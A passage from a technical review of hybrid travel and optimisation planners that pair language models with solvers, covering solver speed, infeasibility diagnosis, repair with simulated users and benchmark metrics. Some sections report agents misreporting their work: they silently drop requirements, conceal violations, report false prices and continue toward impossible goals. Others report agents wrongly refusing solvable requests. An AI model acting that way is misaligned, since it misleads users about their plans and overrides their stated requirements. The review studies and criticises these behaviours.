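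Five kinds of place can be visited in only 120 different orders, or 325 if the search also considers shorter trips. The method is fast because there are so few orders to check, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the method won't scale to long lists.

They compared LLMAP with two versions of an SMT method based on Hao and colleagues' pipeline, and with a language model that planned the route itself:

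| Method | Reading the request | Planning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMAP | 1.49 s | 0.29 s | 1.78 s |
| SMT solver | 1.49 s | 9.32 s | 10.81 s |
| SMT solver, must complete all errands | 1.49 s | 28.38 s | 29.87 s |
| Language model alone | – | 18.89 s | 18.89 s |

With LLMAP, the user spends most of the 1.78 seconds waiting for the language model, even though it is a small one (Llama 3.2-3B), so they would hardly notice a faster search.

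The comparison is weak evidence about SMT solvers in general, because the two baselines also produced poor routes. The first completed only 13.9% of the errands, since nothing led it to stop along the way. The second completed all of them but broke a required order in 60% of cases and visited closed places in 22%. Yuan and colleagues attribute these violations to conflicts between the constraints. But a sound solver given those rules as hard constraints would report that no route exists instead of breaking them, so the baselines must have left out or loosened some of the rules. A better encoding might have been faster or slower.

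LLMAP's speed depends on a shortcut that can miss good routes. It checks opening hours only after it has chosen the best route for a given order of errands. Suppose the highest-rated pharmacy closes at noon and a lower-rated one nearby stays open. If the best route reaches the first pharmacy at one o'clock, the search discards that order of errands without trying the second pharmacy. It may then drop the pharmacy stop from the trip, even though the user could have gone to the second one.

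When the search received perfectly translated requests, it completed 96.7% of the errands, so the shortcut can't have done much harm on the standard Monday morning trips. In a separate test of departure days, completion fell to 50.6% on Sundays. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to closures, which must explain much of it, but the shortcut may also have contributed, because Sundays are when the best-rated place is most likely to be closed while another is open.

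### Correct programs that run slowly

Most teams will have a language model write input for a general solver. Two correct encodings of the same problem can take very different amounts of time to solve. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with EfficientOpt, a benchmark of 561 optimisation tasks, each with a conventional encoding and an expert one that uses the same data. Eleven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote encodings for the tasks, and the solver Gurobi ran them.

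For every model, most of the programs that found the correct optimal value took longer to solve than the expert's program. Li and colleagues built each task around a structure that a known expert technique can exploit, so the difference in solving time is probably smaller on ordinary tasks, where there may be no such technique.

A common reason for slow solving is a weak relaxation. Suppose a variable *x* can be at most 6, and must be at most 2 if the yes-or-no variable *z* is 1. Both of these constraints express the rule correctly:

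*x* ≤ 2 + 8(1 − *z*)

*x* ≤ 2 + 4(1 − *z*)

With *z* at 0 or 1, they allow the same values of *x* from 0 to 6. But when the relaxation sets *z* to one half, the first allows *x* up to 6, and the second only up to 4. The second therefore gives a tighter bound, which lets the solver discard more branches.

Two programs by GPT-5.5 show how large the effect can be. The first assigns departments to cities, where communication costs depend on the locations of each pair of departments. GPT-5.5 created a yes-or-no variable for each pair of departments in each pair of cities, equal to 1 if both assignments hold. Its constraints work for whole numbers, but the relaxation can place half of each department in one city and half in another. All the pair variables can then be zero, which removes the communication costs and makes the bound too low. The expert required the variables for each pair to add up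 to the departments' own assignments, which forces the relaxation to include communication costs. GPT-5.5's version took about 178 times as long to solve as the expert's.

The other task was to choose production methods for 96,000 blocks of work that share a limited supply of labour. GPT-5.5 used a variable for each method in each block, ten per block. The expert encoding instead looks for a price of labour:

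minimise *R*λ + *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … , with *u*ᵢ ≥ *v*ᵢₖ − λ*r*ᵢₖ for every method *k*

*R* is the total labour, λ is its price, and *v*ᵢₖ and *r*ᵢₖ are the value and labour of method *k* in block *i*. *u*ᵢ is the highest value block *i* can yield after subtracting the price of its labour. This formulation needs only 96,001 variables. GPT-5.5's version took about 236 times as long as this one.

The same idea gives a bound for the day trip. At a price of 0.27 points per euro, the budget is worth 30 × 0.27 = 8.1 points. Subtracting the ticket prices in points leaves the museum worth 0.14, the garden 2 and the gallery 0.76, while the tower is worth less than its ticket. Adding the three positive values to the budget's 8.1 gives 11, the same bound as before. In the production task, the best price gives the exact optimum rather than just a bound, because the methods can be mixed in any proportion.

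A smaller encoding is not reliably faster, though. Among correct programs with fewer variables and fewer linear constraints than the expert's, 57% took longer to solve, so a developer has to time an encoding rather than judge it by its size. The timing should include the code that reads the data and builds the problem for the solver, because Li and colleagues found that a slower set-up can cancel out faster solving.

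Average times can also mislead. For the typical model, the slowest tenth of correctly solved tasks took roughly 70% of the solver time. Two models can therefore have similar median times and very different averages. For a system with a ten-second limit, the useful figure is the share of requests that finish within ten seconds.

Asking the model for a faster program is risky, since Wang, Song and colleagues found in *Formalize, Don't Optimize* that such prompts led models to add invalid limits. It is safer to start with a plain encoding, test any faster version against it on small problems, and keep the faster version only if the optimal values agree and its plans pass the same checker. This takes time, but a team that solves the same kind of problem every day has to do it only once.

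### Agents compared with professional experts

Real projects also require finding out what the problem is. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 31 tasks from paid consulting projects in ten industries, worth $3.68 million in total. Each agent received the client's original brief and data and could question a simulated client, which revealed business facts but gave no help with the mathematics. Eleven models attempted each task five times, using the coding tool Claude Code.

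A hidden checker tested whether each solution was feasible. If it was, the benchmark compared its objective value with that of a human expert's solution that the client had accepted, which counts as 100%. Infeasible solutions get a combined score of zero.

| Model | Feasible | Quality when feasible | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 97.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5% | 100.6% | 85.0% |
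| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.6% | 100.4% | 82.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.4% | 100.0% | 77.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 62.6% | 101.0% | 63.2% |
| Hy3 | 45.2% | 96.9% | 43.8% |

Several models scored above 100% for quality, so at least some of the experts' plans were not optimal, even though they were the best the experts had found and the clients were satisfied. Comparing a plan with an expert's therefore does not measure its optimality gap. A plan that matches the expert's may still be well short of optimal, and without a bound on the optimum, nobody knows by how much.

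The quality column also leaves out the tasks each model failed, so it covers different tasks for each model. GLM-5.3-Flash has the highest quality, at 101%, but it failed in more than a third of its attempts, perhaps including the hardest tasks, so its score is not evidence that it optimises better than Grok 4.6.

The models differ far more in feasibility than in quality. Grok 4.6's combined score would have risen from 86.6% to 88.4% if its solutions had matched the experts' quality without being feasible more often, and to 97.9% if they had all been feasible at their current quality. An agent with an hour left should therefore usually check the constraints and ask the client about anything unclear before it tries to improve the objective.

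## When no plan meets every requirement

A search can end without a plan because the request is impossible, the encoding is wrong or the search ran out of time. The user sees the same result in each case, but the remedies differ. If the request is impossible, the user has to drop or relax a requirement. The system should correct an encoding error without asking the user to give up anything.

### Telling the causes apart

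A solver's status shows whether the search finished. The SMT solver Z3 returns "sat", "unsat" or "unknown", and a program should treat a timeout as "unknown". Hao and colleagues, whose pipeline translates travel requests for Z3, set a limit of 30 minutes per request. About 15 of the 1,180 validation and test requests in the TravelPlanner benchmark exceeded it. The benchmark's requests are all meant to be solvable, so reporting "no plan exists" after a timeout would have been wrong.

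SAT, SMT, constraint-programming and integer-programming solvers can prove that no plan meets every requirement, provided they finish running. A classical planner can also prove this once it has searched every reachable state. ChinaTravel's planner and a language model that plans directly cannot, because neither is guaranteed to find a plan when one exists.

When a solver proves that no plan exists, the proof applies only to the constraints as encoded. If a language model turns "back by four" into 04:00, the solver will correctly prove that no day trip starting at 10:00 can meet that deadline. It would return the same status for a request that really is impossible, so the status alone isn't enough to identify the error.

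### Finding the requirements that clash

An unsatisfiable core is a set of constraints that no plan can meet together. Suppose the day-trip visitor insists on both the museum (A) and the tower (C). The core has three members:

- visit the museum
- visit the tower
- spend at most 30 euros

The two tickets cost 33 euros. The six-hour limit isn't in the core, because the visitor could see the museum at 10:00 and the tower at 14:00.

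The program labels each requirement, and the solver reports which ones it used to prove that no plan meets them all. These requirements form the core. The proof may use requirements it doesn't need, so Z3's core can be larger than necessary. A program can shrink it by removing one requirement at a time and solving again. For example, suppose the core includes a six-hour limit, a budget, and visits to the museum and the tower. Without the time limit, the two visits still exceed the budget, so the limit can stay out. If the program then removes the budget, the solver finds a plan, so the budget must go back in.

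Integer-programming solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX have a similar tool. *OptiChat* (2025), which uses GPT-4 to explain optimisation models to their users, calls the tool's result an irreducible infeasible subset. The constraints in this subset cannot all be met together, but removing any one of them makes the rest satisfiable.

A core can also expose a bad encoding. For the 04:00 mistake, the core would contain the 10:00 start and the 04:00 finish, so the visitor would see at once what went wrong. For the Trip.com customer whose encoding required a hotel named exactly "Jiuzhaigou", it would contain the requirement on the hotel's name.

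The conflict also depends on facts that the user can't change, such as ticket prices. OptiChat's example is a chemical plant that can't reach a concentration of 99% with its current resources. Many changes to the optimization model would make it solvable, but some of them aren't possible at the plant. A system should therefore keep prices and opening hours fixed and suggest changes only to the user's own requirements.

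### Options to put to the user

Changing any one of the three requirements in the core makes the day trip possible:

| Change | Best plan | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the budget to €33 | Museum, garden, tower | €33 | 11 |
| Drop the museum | Garden, gallery, tower | €27 | 10 |
| Drop the tower | Museum, gallery | €30 | 9 |

The solver should calculate every row. To find the smallest increase in the budget, it can allow a cost of up to 30 + *s* euros and minimise *s*, which gives *s* = 3. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes this method, in which the solver adds "slack" to constraints and penalises its use. The visitor may prefer a larger increase, since another 12 euros would pay for the gallery instead of the garden and raise the score to 13.

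The language model can then put the options into words:

> The museum and the tower cost €33 together, which is €3 over your budget. If you can spend €33, you can see both, with the garden in between. To stay within €30, you could skip the museum and see the garden, the gallery and the tower, or skip the tower and see the museum and the gallery. Which would you prefer?

The visitor might answer, "€33 is fine, but I'd like the gallery instead of the garden." This resolves the original conflict but creates a new one, because the museum, the gallery and the tower together cost €45. The solver must therefore check the revised request before the system confirms that it can be met.

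Some systems choose the change themselves. *AWARE-US* (2026) relaxes the requirement that the user values least, and compares ways of estimating those values, such as asking about each requirement or reading the whole conversation. In the day trip, the tower scores 4 and the museum 5, so this rule would drop the tower. But the best day without the tower scores 9, and the best day without the museum scores 10. The value of a requirement doesn't reflect what the visitor could do if it were dropped, so the system should show the visitor the resulting plans.

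A visitor may also want to question a plan that works. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a system that answers "why is this unsolvable?", "why not this?" and "what if?" by calculating minimal conflicts between goals. Suppose the visitor's plan includes the garden, the gallery and the tower, and the visitor asks why the museum is missing. The museum and the tower together exceed the budget, and the museum, the garden and the gallery together take too much time. To add the museum, the visitor must give up the tower and either the garden or the gallery.

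### Repairing requests with simulated users

Hao and colleagues tested this kind of conversation. When Z3 finds a request impossible, GPT-4 receives the reasons, looks up more information and suggests a change. In one example, there was no flight from St. Petersburg to Rockford, so the model searched for destinations with flights and proposed one. The user can agree, refuse or state a preference. Once they settle on a change, the model edits the code and Z3 runs again.

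The researchers wrote 39 impossible requests for international trips at Christmas and altered 12 TravelPlanner requests to make them impossible. Most of the Christmas requests had at least two problems, such as a small budget and no non-stop flight. One simulated user accepted every suggestion, while each of the others refused to change one thing, such as the budget or the destination. Success meant reaching a feasible plan within ten rounds, except where the table gives another limit.

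| Version | Christmas trips | TravelPlanner trips |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| Full system, up to 20 rounds | 81.6% | 91.7% |
| Model doesn't receive the solver's reasons | 63.7% | 80.0% |
| User answers only yes or no | 70.8% | 70.9% |
| No solver, one attempt | 25.2% | 25.0% |

The solver made the largest difference, although the version without it had only one attempt. Extra attempts probably don't explain the whole gap, because the full system had already repaired 63.7% of the Christmas requests within three rounds.

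The yes-or-no averages leave out the user who always agreed. Without that user, the full system's averages fall to 76.4% and 83.3%, so letting users explain a refusal added about 6 and 12 percentage points.

On the Christmas trips, users who wouldn't change their budget were the hardest to help. The full system succeeded for 59.0% of their requests, one request fewer than the version that hid the solver's reasons from the model. Those reasons can show that the budget is too small, but they don't identify a cheaper trip that would fit it.

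Each round for these users took 34 seconds and cost 65 cents, and the successful repairs needed 2.2 rounds on average. The test didn't measure whether anyone would want the repaired trip. A real traveller with family in Rockford might rather take a connecting flight than change destination.

### When a number is missing or wrong

Sometimes the requirement that should change is one the user never stated. Suppose the visitor asks for the gallery and the tower on "a modest budget", and the language model guesses 20 euros. The tickets cost 27 euros, so the solver reports that no plan exists, even though the visitor would spend 30. If the conflicting requirements include a guessed number, the system should ask about that number before it asks the user to give anything up.

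*SAILOR* (Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández, 2026) describes a system that asks such questions, though not specifically for impossible requests. A language model writes a Gurobi program and lists the numbers it had to guess. The system varies each guess and solves the program again to estimate how much that guess matters. It then asks the user about one guess, puts the answer into the program, and repeats.

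The researchers tested the system on 1,723 problems from seven benchmarks, with important numbers hidden and a simulated user to answer its questions. Across the benchmarks, the final objective value matched the benchmark's on 27.0% to 87.6% of problems, compared with 5.6% to 34.2% when the system kept its guesses. It asked an average of 1.4 to 5.7 questions per problem.

Real users would probably need to be asked more questions, because the simulated user knew every answer and gave the exact number even when asked only whether a value was above or below a threshold. Ranking questions by their effect on the solution had no clear benefit. The average was 66.4% with the ranking and 66.1% without it.

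The quality of the translation mattered much more. On one benchmark, replacing GPT-5.3-Codex with GPT-4o-mini as the translator reduced the share of matches from 87.6% to 44.4%. Asking for the budget can't help if the encoding has no budget constraint.

A repair can also make a model solvable without correcting the wrong number that made it infeasible. *OptiRepair* (2026) considers supply-chain models that might be infeasible because of a wrong capacity limit, overstated demand or a mistaken delivery time. Raising the capacity could make the model solvable in all three cases, but it would be the right correction only in the first. Two 8-billion-parameter language models trained for this work had a success rate of 81.7%, compared with 42.2% for the best general models.

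### Scheduling without a refusal

Another design always returns the best compromise. *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) describes a meeting scheduler called MeetMate that works this way. As the user chats, a language model adds, removes or reorders constraints, and writes each one as a Python function that accepts or rejects a possible time. The program then picks the time whose satisfied constraints have the highest total weight, using weights that follow a strict order of priority. Meeting times are few enough that MeetMate can test them all without a constraint-programming solver.

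When no meeting time meets every requirement, MeetMate still suggests one and never reports that the request is impossible. For example, it might suggest a time with the note "This time is before 11am on Tuesday, but Anton cannot attend." The language model sets each requirement's priority from the user's wording, so "I need to" ranks higher than "if possible". If the user replies that Anton must be there, his attendance becomes the top priority.

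Lawless and colleagues had 64 employees of a technology company keep a diary of the meetings they arranged, to find out what people ask for. The 114 entries showed that calendars often lacked relevant facts, such as when someone had to collect a child. In a test based on the diaries, 95.8% of the meeting times that GPT-4's functions accepted were correct, and the functions accepted 94.0% of the meeting times they should have. The component that decided whether the system had enough information to apply a request was right only about 80% of the time.

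Ten people then tried MeetMate, running on GPT-3, on tasks designed to be difficult. The language model made 14 errors. In one, it turned "after 11am" into "before 11am". It also reversed the inequality in a rule about meeting within 24 hours, and a participant invented a different explanation for the odd suggestion that resulted. Participants couldn't see the list of constraints or the code, so they had no way to find the fault.

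The study also shows why a note about the compromise may not be enough. Three participants missed the explanations, and one said MeetMate should have asked whether the time was flexible. Another participant said they always wanted the earliest available slot, then realised they wouldn't accept one at 5:30 pm. People may not know what they are willing to give up until they see a concrete plan.

### How often agents recognise an impossible request

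*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a travel benchmark with 533 solvable requests and 267 provably impossible ones. In 89 of the impossible requests, the user requires a hotel, attraction or type of car that doesn't exist. In another 89, a necessary direct flight is missing, and in the remaining 89, the budget is below the lowest possible cost. On the impossible requests, an agent scores only if it refuses and names the right cause.

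GPT-5.6 did this for 97.0% of the impossible requests. The median of the 15 agents was 84.3%, while Nova-2-Lite scored 28.8% and Qwen3-Next-80B 23.2%. The instructions made the task easier by listing the three possible causes and telling agents to look up a name before declaring it missing. The agents also couldn't ask the user anything, so the test doesn't measure how well they would negotiate a change.

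A high score on impossible requests doesn't measure how often a model wrongly calls solvable requests impossible. GPT-5.6 misjudged feasibility in 4.4% of all 800 requests, or about 35. Only eight of those errors were on impossible requests, so it misjudged about 27 solvable requests, or 5% of all the solvable ones.

That rate matters because most real requests are probably solvable. If one request in 20 were unsolvable and all of GPT-5.6's errors on solvable requests were refusals, about half of its refusals would be wrong. A system should therefore confirm a refusal with a complete solver wherever it can.

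### Changing a requirement without asking

Users can see a false refusal, but they may never notice that a system has changed their request without saying so. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes two ways of hiding a conflict. An agent may use a feasible variant without saying that the original was impossible, as when it returns the garden, the gallery and the tower and doesn't mention the museum. Or it may appear to satisfy the request by concealing a violation, as when it lists the museum and the tower and gives their total as 30 euros.

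*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) gave agents goals they couldn't reach, such as finding a product that didn't exist. The agents could always report the problem or message the user, but they often carried on as if the goal were possible. A hybrid planner does the same when its repair loop drops a constraint to clear an error.

A hard constraint should therefore change only with the user's consent. An instruction in the prompt is not enough to ensure this, so the program should store the approved requirements where the language model can propose changes but can't make them. The final checker should test the plan against these approved requirements rather than the model's latest encoding. A 33-euro day would then fail the check until the visitor had agreed to spend 33 euros.

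The interface can reduce the number of questions. *U-Define* has users mark their rules as hard or soft, so the system can relax only the soft ones. In LAPPI, by Kuroki and colleagues, the user enters the time limit directly, so the language model never sets it.

Users can also consent in advance, for example by allowing "up to 35 euros if necessary", which is useful when nobody will be available to answer. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) describes a drone planner with similar limits. When a mission is impossible, the language model chooses only whether to relax a condition itself or its timing. The solver calculates the smallest change, and the safety constraints stay fixed.

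There are some requirements the system should never suggest dropping. If a visitor uses a wheelchair, for example, it shouldn't suggest giving up step-free access, even if doing so would allow a higher-scoring plan.

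## Measuring how reliable the whole system is

Each part of a hybrid planner can look good on its own while the whole system fails often. Suppose a language model writes a faithful encoding for 80% of requests, and the solver finds a valid plan in time for 95% of those encodings. The system then succeeds on 76% of requests:

success rate = share of faithful encodings × share of those solved in time = 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

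The hybrid's 76% success rate is an improvement only if the same language model succeeds less often when it plans directly. If direct planning succeeds 80% of the time, the hybrid would need faithful encodings for about 84% of requests to match it (0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84).

The calculation is only approximate. Long requests tend to be hard both to translate and to solve, so the two kinds of failure can overlap. If 20 of 100 test requests have unfaithful encodings and five time out, the system succeeds on 80 requests when all five timeouts are among the unfaithful encodings, and on 75 when none are. A wrong encoding can also lead to the right plan by luck. If the model writes a budget of 32 euros for the day trip instead of 30, the best plan is still the garden, the gallery and the tower.

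### Failures that users can see and failures they can't

Direct planning often breaks rules that apply to any trip. When Shao and colleagues had language models plan ChinaTravel trips without a solver, the models called tools that didn't exist, kept repeating the same query, and left out the train home. Sometimes a model detected that its plan was over budget but returned it anyway. A careful reader can spot many of these errors, and a program can catch a missing train or a visit to a closed museum without knowing what the traveller asked for.

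A hybrid system's errors are harder to spot because its plan obeys every rule in the encoding. If the language model leaves a traveller's request for a vegetarian lunch out of the encoding, the plan can still pass every general check, and the traveller may not discover the mistake until the meal.

In the 76% example, suppose the solver times out equally often on faithful and unfaithful encodings. Then out of 100 requests, 76 get a correct plan, five get no plan, and 19 get a plan for the wrong problem. Those 19 make up most of the 24 failures, and they look like successes because the system still returns a plan.

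### Five pass rates for the same system

Benchmarks count successes in several ways, and the same system can score several times higher under one method than another. Suppose ten travellers each state five requirements, and a system returns eight plans. Three plans meet all five requirements, and the other five meet four each. Four of the eight plans obey the general rules of travel, such as opening hours. Two of those four meet all five requirements, and the other two miss one.

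| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery rate | Plans returned / requests = 8/10 | 80% |
| Micro pass rate | Requirements met / all requirements = 35/50 | 70% |
| Conditional pass rate | Requirements met by plans that obey every travel rule / all requirements = 18/50 | 36% |
| Macro pass rate | Plans that meet every requirement / requests = 3/10 | 30% |
| Final pass rate | Plans that meet every requirement and obey every travel rule / requests = 2/10 | 20% |

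The delivery rate counts any plan in the right format. When GPT-4o planned directly for ChinaTravel's 154 requests from student volunteers, it delivered plans for 96.1% of them, but none passed. Bad translation can even raise the delivery rate. With a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Shao and colleagues' hybrid delivered plans for 59.1% of these requests using the model's own encodings and 40.9% using reference encodings, but its final pass rate was higher with the reference encodings (30.5% versus 28.6%). The model's own encodings had probably left out constraints, which made plans easier to find.

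The micro rate gives partial credit, so a system can score well by meeting the easy requirements. In the same test, GPT-4o's plans met 72.4% of the volunteers' requirements, but none of the plans passed.

The macro rate removes the partial credit but covers only one group of constraints at a time. GPT-4o with a worked example met all of the traveller's requirements on 70.6% of ChinaTravel's 300 easy requests, yet none of its plans obeyed all the travel rules. A model can meet the requirements while breaking the rules by, for example, reporting a false price that fits the budget. Shao and colleagues introduced the conditional rate to detect such shortcuts, and GPT-4o's conditional rate was zero.

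The conditional rate still gives partial credit to plans that obey the travel rules. Some benchmarks use a different conditional score, which leaves out every request that failed an earlier test. In the example, two of the four plans that obey the travel rules meet every requirement, so a developer could report a success rate of 50%. A system can raise this score by answering only the easy requests.

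The final pass rate is the strictest of the five metrics, but it tests only what the reference encodings contain. It also scores a missing plan the same as a wrong one, although a traveller who gets no plan at least knows to look elsewhere.

### Translation and search on ChinaTravel

By the final pass rate, the hybrid was far ahead of direct planning on ChinaTravel. These are the results with DeepSeek-V3:

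| Requests | Direct planning | Hybrid | Hybrid with reference encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 easy, written by a language model | About 5% | 52.6% | 74.0% |
| 154 from student volunteers | 2.6% | 37.0% | 45.4% |
| 1,000 from a survey | – | 23.3% | 31.6% |

The direct planner used ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. It passed four of the volunteers' requests, while the hybrid passed 57. With GPT-4o and a worked example, ReAct used about a million input tokens per request and cost $2.43, roughly eight times as much as the hybrid.

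Shao and colleagues conclude that translation is the main bottleneck because the hybrid does substantially better with reference encodings. Their results only partly support this. Perfect translation reduced the failure rate on the volunteers' requests from 63.0% to 54.6%, removing about one failure in eight, and it removed about one in nine on the survey requests. The two other models tested on the survey requests gained fewer percentage points than DeepSeek-V3. Their success rates rose from 11.3% to 12.8% and from 6.4% to 13.8%. Perfect translation removed close to half of the failures only on the easy requests.

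On the volunteers' requests, the hybrid passed 37.0% with its own encodings and 45.4% with reference encodings, a ratio of 81%. As a rough estimate from the error chain, the pass rate might therefore approach 81% if the search never failed and translation stayed the same, compared with 45.4% with perfect translation and the existing search.

The delivery rate also suggests that the search causes most of the remaining failures. Even with reference encodings, the planner delivered nothing for 41.6% of the volunteers' requests. By the benchmark's definition, this means it found no plan that obeyed the travel rules within its five-minute limit. These cases make up about three quarters of the remaining failures, and better translation could not have prevented them.

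The search here was only a preliminary baseline, and translation would become the main bottleneck if the search were much stronger. Translation errors can also produce a workable trip that doesn't match the request. On the survey requests, 42.6% of the hybrid's plans obeyed every travel rule, but only 23.3% also met all of the traveller's requirements, so nearly one traveller in five got a workable trip that didn't match. Some of these plans came from searches that ran out of time and returned the closest match, and the rest probably came from translation errors.

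DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both date from 2024, so the hybrid's fourteenfold lead over direct planning is weak evidence about current models. Using DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, didn't help. It passed none of the volunteers' requests when planning directly and 23.4% in the hybrid. But when Qu and colleagues ran the same pipeline with GPT-5.4 on Trip.com requests, direct planning delivered far more plans than the hybrid.

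ChinaTravel is widely used despite these low scores. *TravelEval*, a benchmark built on its database, notes that ChinaTravel was the official benchmark of the 2025 Travel Planning Challenge at IJCAI, an AI conference. It also lists weaknesses in ChinaTravel's data, including ambiguous fields, incomplete hotel listings and some unofficial sources. Because of these weaknesses, a plan that passes on ChinaTravel can still fail in the real city.

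### GPT-5.6 on TREK's solvable requests

TREK, the benchmark from July 2026 that tested whether agents recognise impossible requests, also includes 533 solvable ones. Qi and colleagues invented a consistent world of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in 375 cities. An agent can make up to 15 calls to search this world and submit a plan. Looking up travel times doesn't count towards this limit. The agent has no planning solver. A fixed program scores the plan, and every solvable request comes with a reference plan that gets a perfect score.

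Most requests name one or more of 13 types of traveller, such as "with children" or "business travelers". Each type has implicit needs, which the request doesn't spell out but which the bookings must meet. A plan counts as fully correct only if it passes every test that applies. The table shows how often four of the 15 agents passed:

| Test | GPT-5.6 | Kimi-K2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Nova-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
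| Fully correct plan | 46.2% | 17.1% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| Includes every requested item | 87.2% | 80.7% | 85.0% | 21.8% |
| Every booking exists | 94.9% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 72.2% |
| Covers every city (multi-city trips) | 90.4% | 90.1% | 93.3% | 62.1% |
| Stays within budget | 94.7% | 91.7% | 91.4% | 73.0% |
| Respects opening hours | 94.6% | 83.1% | 89.9% | 40.5% |
| Leaves enough travel time | 86.7% | 49.3% | 14.6% | 10.5% |
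| Meets implicit needs | 46.3% | 26.9% | 22.7% | 10.4% |

The median agent made a fully correct plan for 6.6% of the requests. Some failures came from relying on real-world knowledge. For example, Nova-Pro scheduled a visit to the Hagia Sophia, which is in Istanbul but not in TREK's version of the city.

GPT-5.6 met the implicit needs in fewer than half of the cases where they applied, but passed every other test at least 86.7% of the time. This looks like the reverse of a common argument for hybrid planners, which is that language models understand what people want but can't reliably build a feasible plan.

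A rough calculation shows how much each kind of error lowered GPT-5.6's score. About 15% of all TREK's requests name no type of traveller. If the share is similar among the solvable requests, a solver that removed every error except missed implicit needs would raise the rate of fully correct plans from 46% to only about 54%. If GPT-5.6 instead met every implicit need but kept its other errors, the rate would be between 53% and 86%, depending on how often those other errors occurred in the same plans.

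The older argument still holds for weaker models. Kimi-K2.5, the runner-up, left too little travel time in half of its plans, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 85%. Qwen3-Next-80B used the free travel-time tool on 95.6% of requests but still left too little time on 93.8%. A solver given the same times as constraints would not make that mistake.

Part of GPT-5.6's difficulty with implicit needs may be keeping track of many small requirements, rather than understanding travellers. The scoring program checks each type of traveller against the hotel, the attractions and the car in every city. For a family with a pet visiting three cities, that can mean 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 checks. An agent that passed each check independently 96% of the time would pass all 18 in only about 48% of plans. Solvers are good at keeping track of such requirements. Once a language model has listed suitable facilities, an encoding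 can require one of them in every city.

### Whether facility lists measure needs fairly

For each type of traveller, TREK has a list of suitable facilities, and a booking usually passes if it offers any one of them. The agents don't see the lists. Their instructions say that the score depends on the traveller's needs and that they should work out the right facilities themselves.

The check can be too easy to pass. A hotel passes for a disabled traveller if it has any one of accessible entrances, ramps or lifts, adapted rooms and bathrooms, or Braille signage. A hotel with Braille signs and no ramp therefore passes for a wheelchair user.

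The test can also be too hard to pass. An attraction counts as suitable for a family only if it has family restrooms or nursing rooms, which matter little to parents of a twelve-year-old. A business traveller's attraction must have high-speed Wi-Fi. A luxury hotel needs five stars and at least one of a spa, gym, premium bedding or bar. An agent can make a sensible choice in each case and still fail because it didn't guess the required features.

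Qi and colleagues cite surveys as evidence that each group of travellers exists and has broadly these concerns, but say they chose the specific lists themselves. They also dropped an earlier rule that treated 19 pairs of traveller types as incompatible, such as disabled travellers paired with nightlife enthusiasts. An audit had found no support for those conflicts in the data, and several of the pairs reflected stereotypes.

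The requests also state the type of traveller outright. A real user is more likely to write "my grandmother struggles with stairs", and the system has to infer that she needs a lift. TREK leaves this harder test to future work.

The lists are the same for every agent, so they allow a fair comparison between agents, but they don't give a good estimate of how many real travellers would be satisfied. People rated the realism of TREK's reference plans at an average of 4.25 out of 5, but nobody has compared human ratings of the agents' plans with the automatic scores. A simple way to interpret the 46.3% would be to rerun the test with the lists given to the agents. A sharp rise in the score would mean that the main difficulty was guessing what the lists contained, while little change would mean that it was finding and booking the right facilities.

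TREK has other limits. The researchers ran each agent only once, and the Claude models were unavailable where they ran the test. GPT-5.6 is no longer the newest model, so 46.2% is best read as a minimum for what agents can do.

### Pace, budgets and missing evidence

In *Trip+*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between feasible and suitable plans, using different measures. Their benchmark has 153 conversations in which a simulated traveller changes plans, gives unclear instructions or runs into bad weather. At each turn, the agent has to return a plan, ask a question or say that no solution exists. Of 18 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the best plans overall. On a scale from 0 to 1, its plans scored 0.88 for feasibility and 0.90 for hard constraints, but 0.64 for preferences.

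Other language models then played the traveller and rated each activity for things like tiredness and stress. No model's plans scored above 0.52. The most common fault was pace, and 99% of the Gemini plans that the benchmark scored had a pacing problem such as too many activities or too little rest.

A fault found in nearly every plan may reflect a problem with the rule as much as with the plans. Chen and colleagues had people check the simulated travellers' reasons on 50 cases, but nobody took the trips, and the simulated travellers are language models, which don't get tired. If itineraries by human travel agents also failed the pace test 99% of the time, the test would be too strict.

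The plan quality scores are also conditional, because they leave out turns where the agent gave the wrong kind of response. Qwen3.5-122B chose the right kind of response only 34% of the time, compared with 85% for Qwen3.5-27B, but their average plan quality scores were almost the same, at 0.64 and 0.65. Someone who read only those scores would think the two models were equally useful.

When conditions such as the weather changed during the conversations, Gemini usually recognised that it had to revise the plan, but its score for carrying out the new request fell to 0.60, and its score for keeping earlier requests was 0.77. A hybrid system could catch many of these lapses by checking each revision against the stored list of approved requirements.

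Results for staying within budget were more mixed. In *TravelEval*, the best language model without tools, GPT-4o, met the budget in 38.3% of its plans, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 31.1%. Two hand-written planning programs met it in 62.7% and 92.2% of cases. The first could exceed the budget to include better attractions, which explains much of the difference between the two. Claude Code, an agent with tools, met the budget in 57.0% of cases overall but only 28.0% on the hardest requests.

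In TREK, by contrast, GPT-5.6 stayed within budget 94.7% of the time. The TravelEval models are older, and most of them had to do the arithmetic without tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had tools, also scored at least 0.95 for budgets in Trip+. Keeping to a total budget is probably no longer a major obstacle for the best agents, but it still is for a model that writes an itinerary in a single answer.

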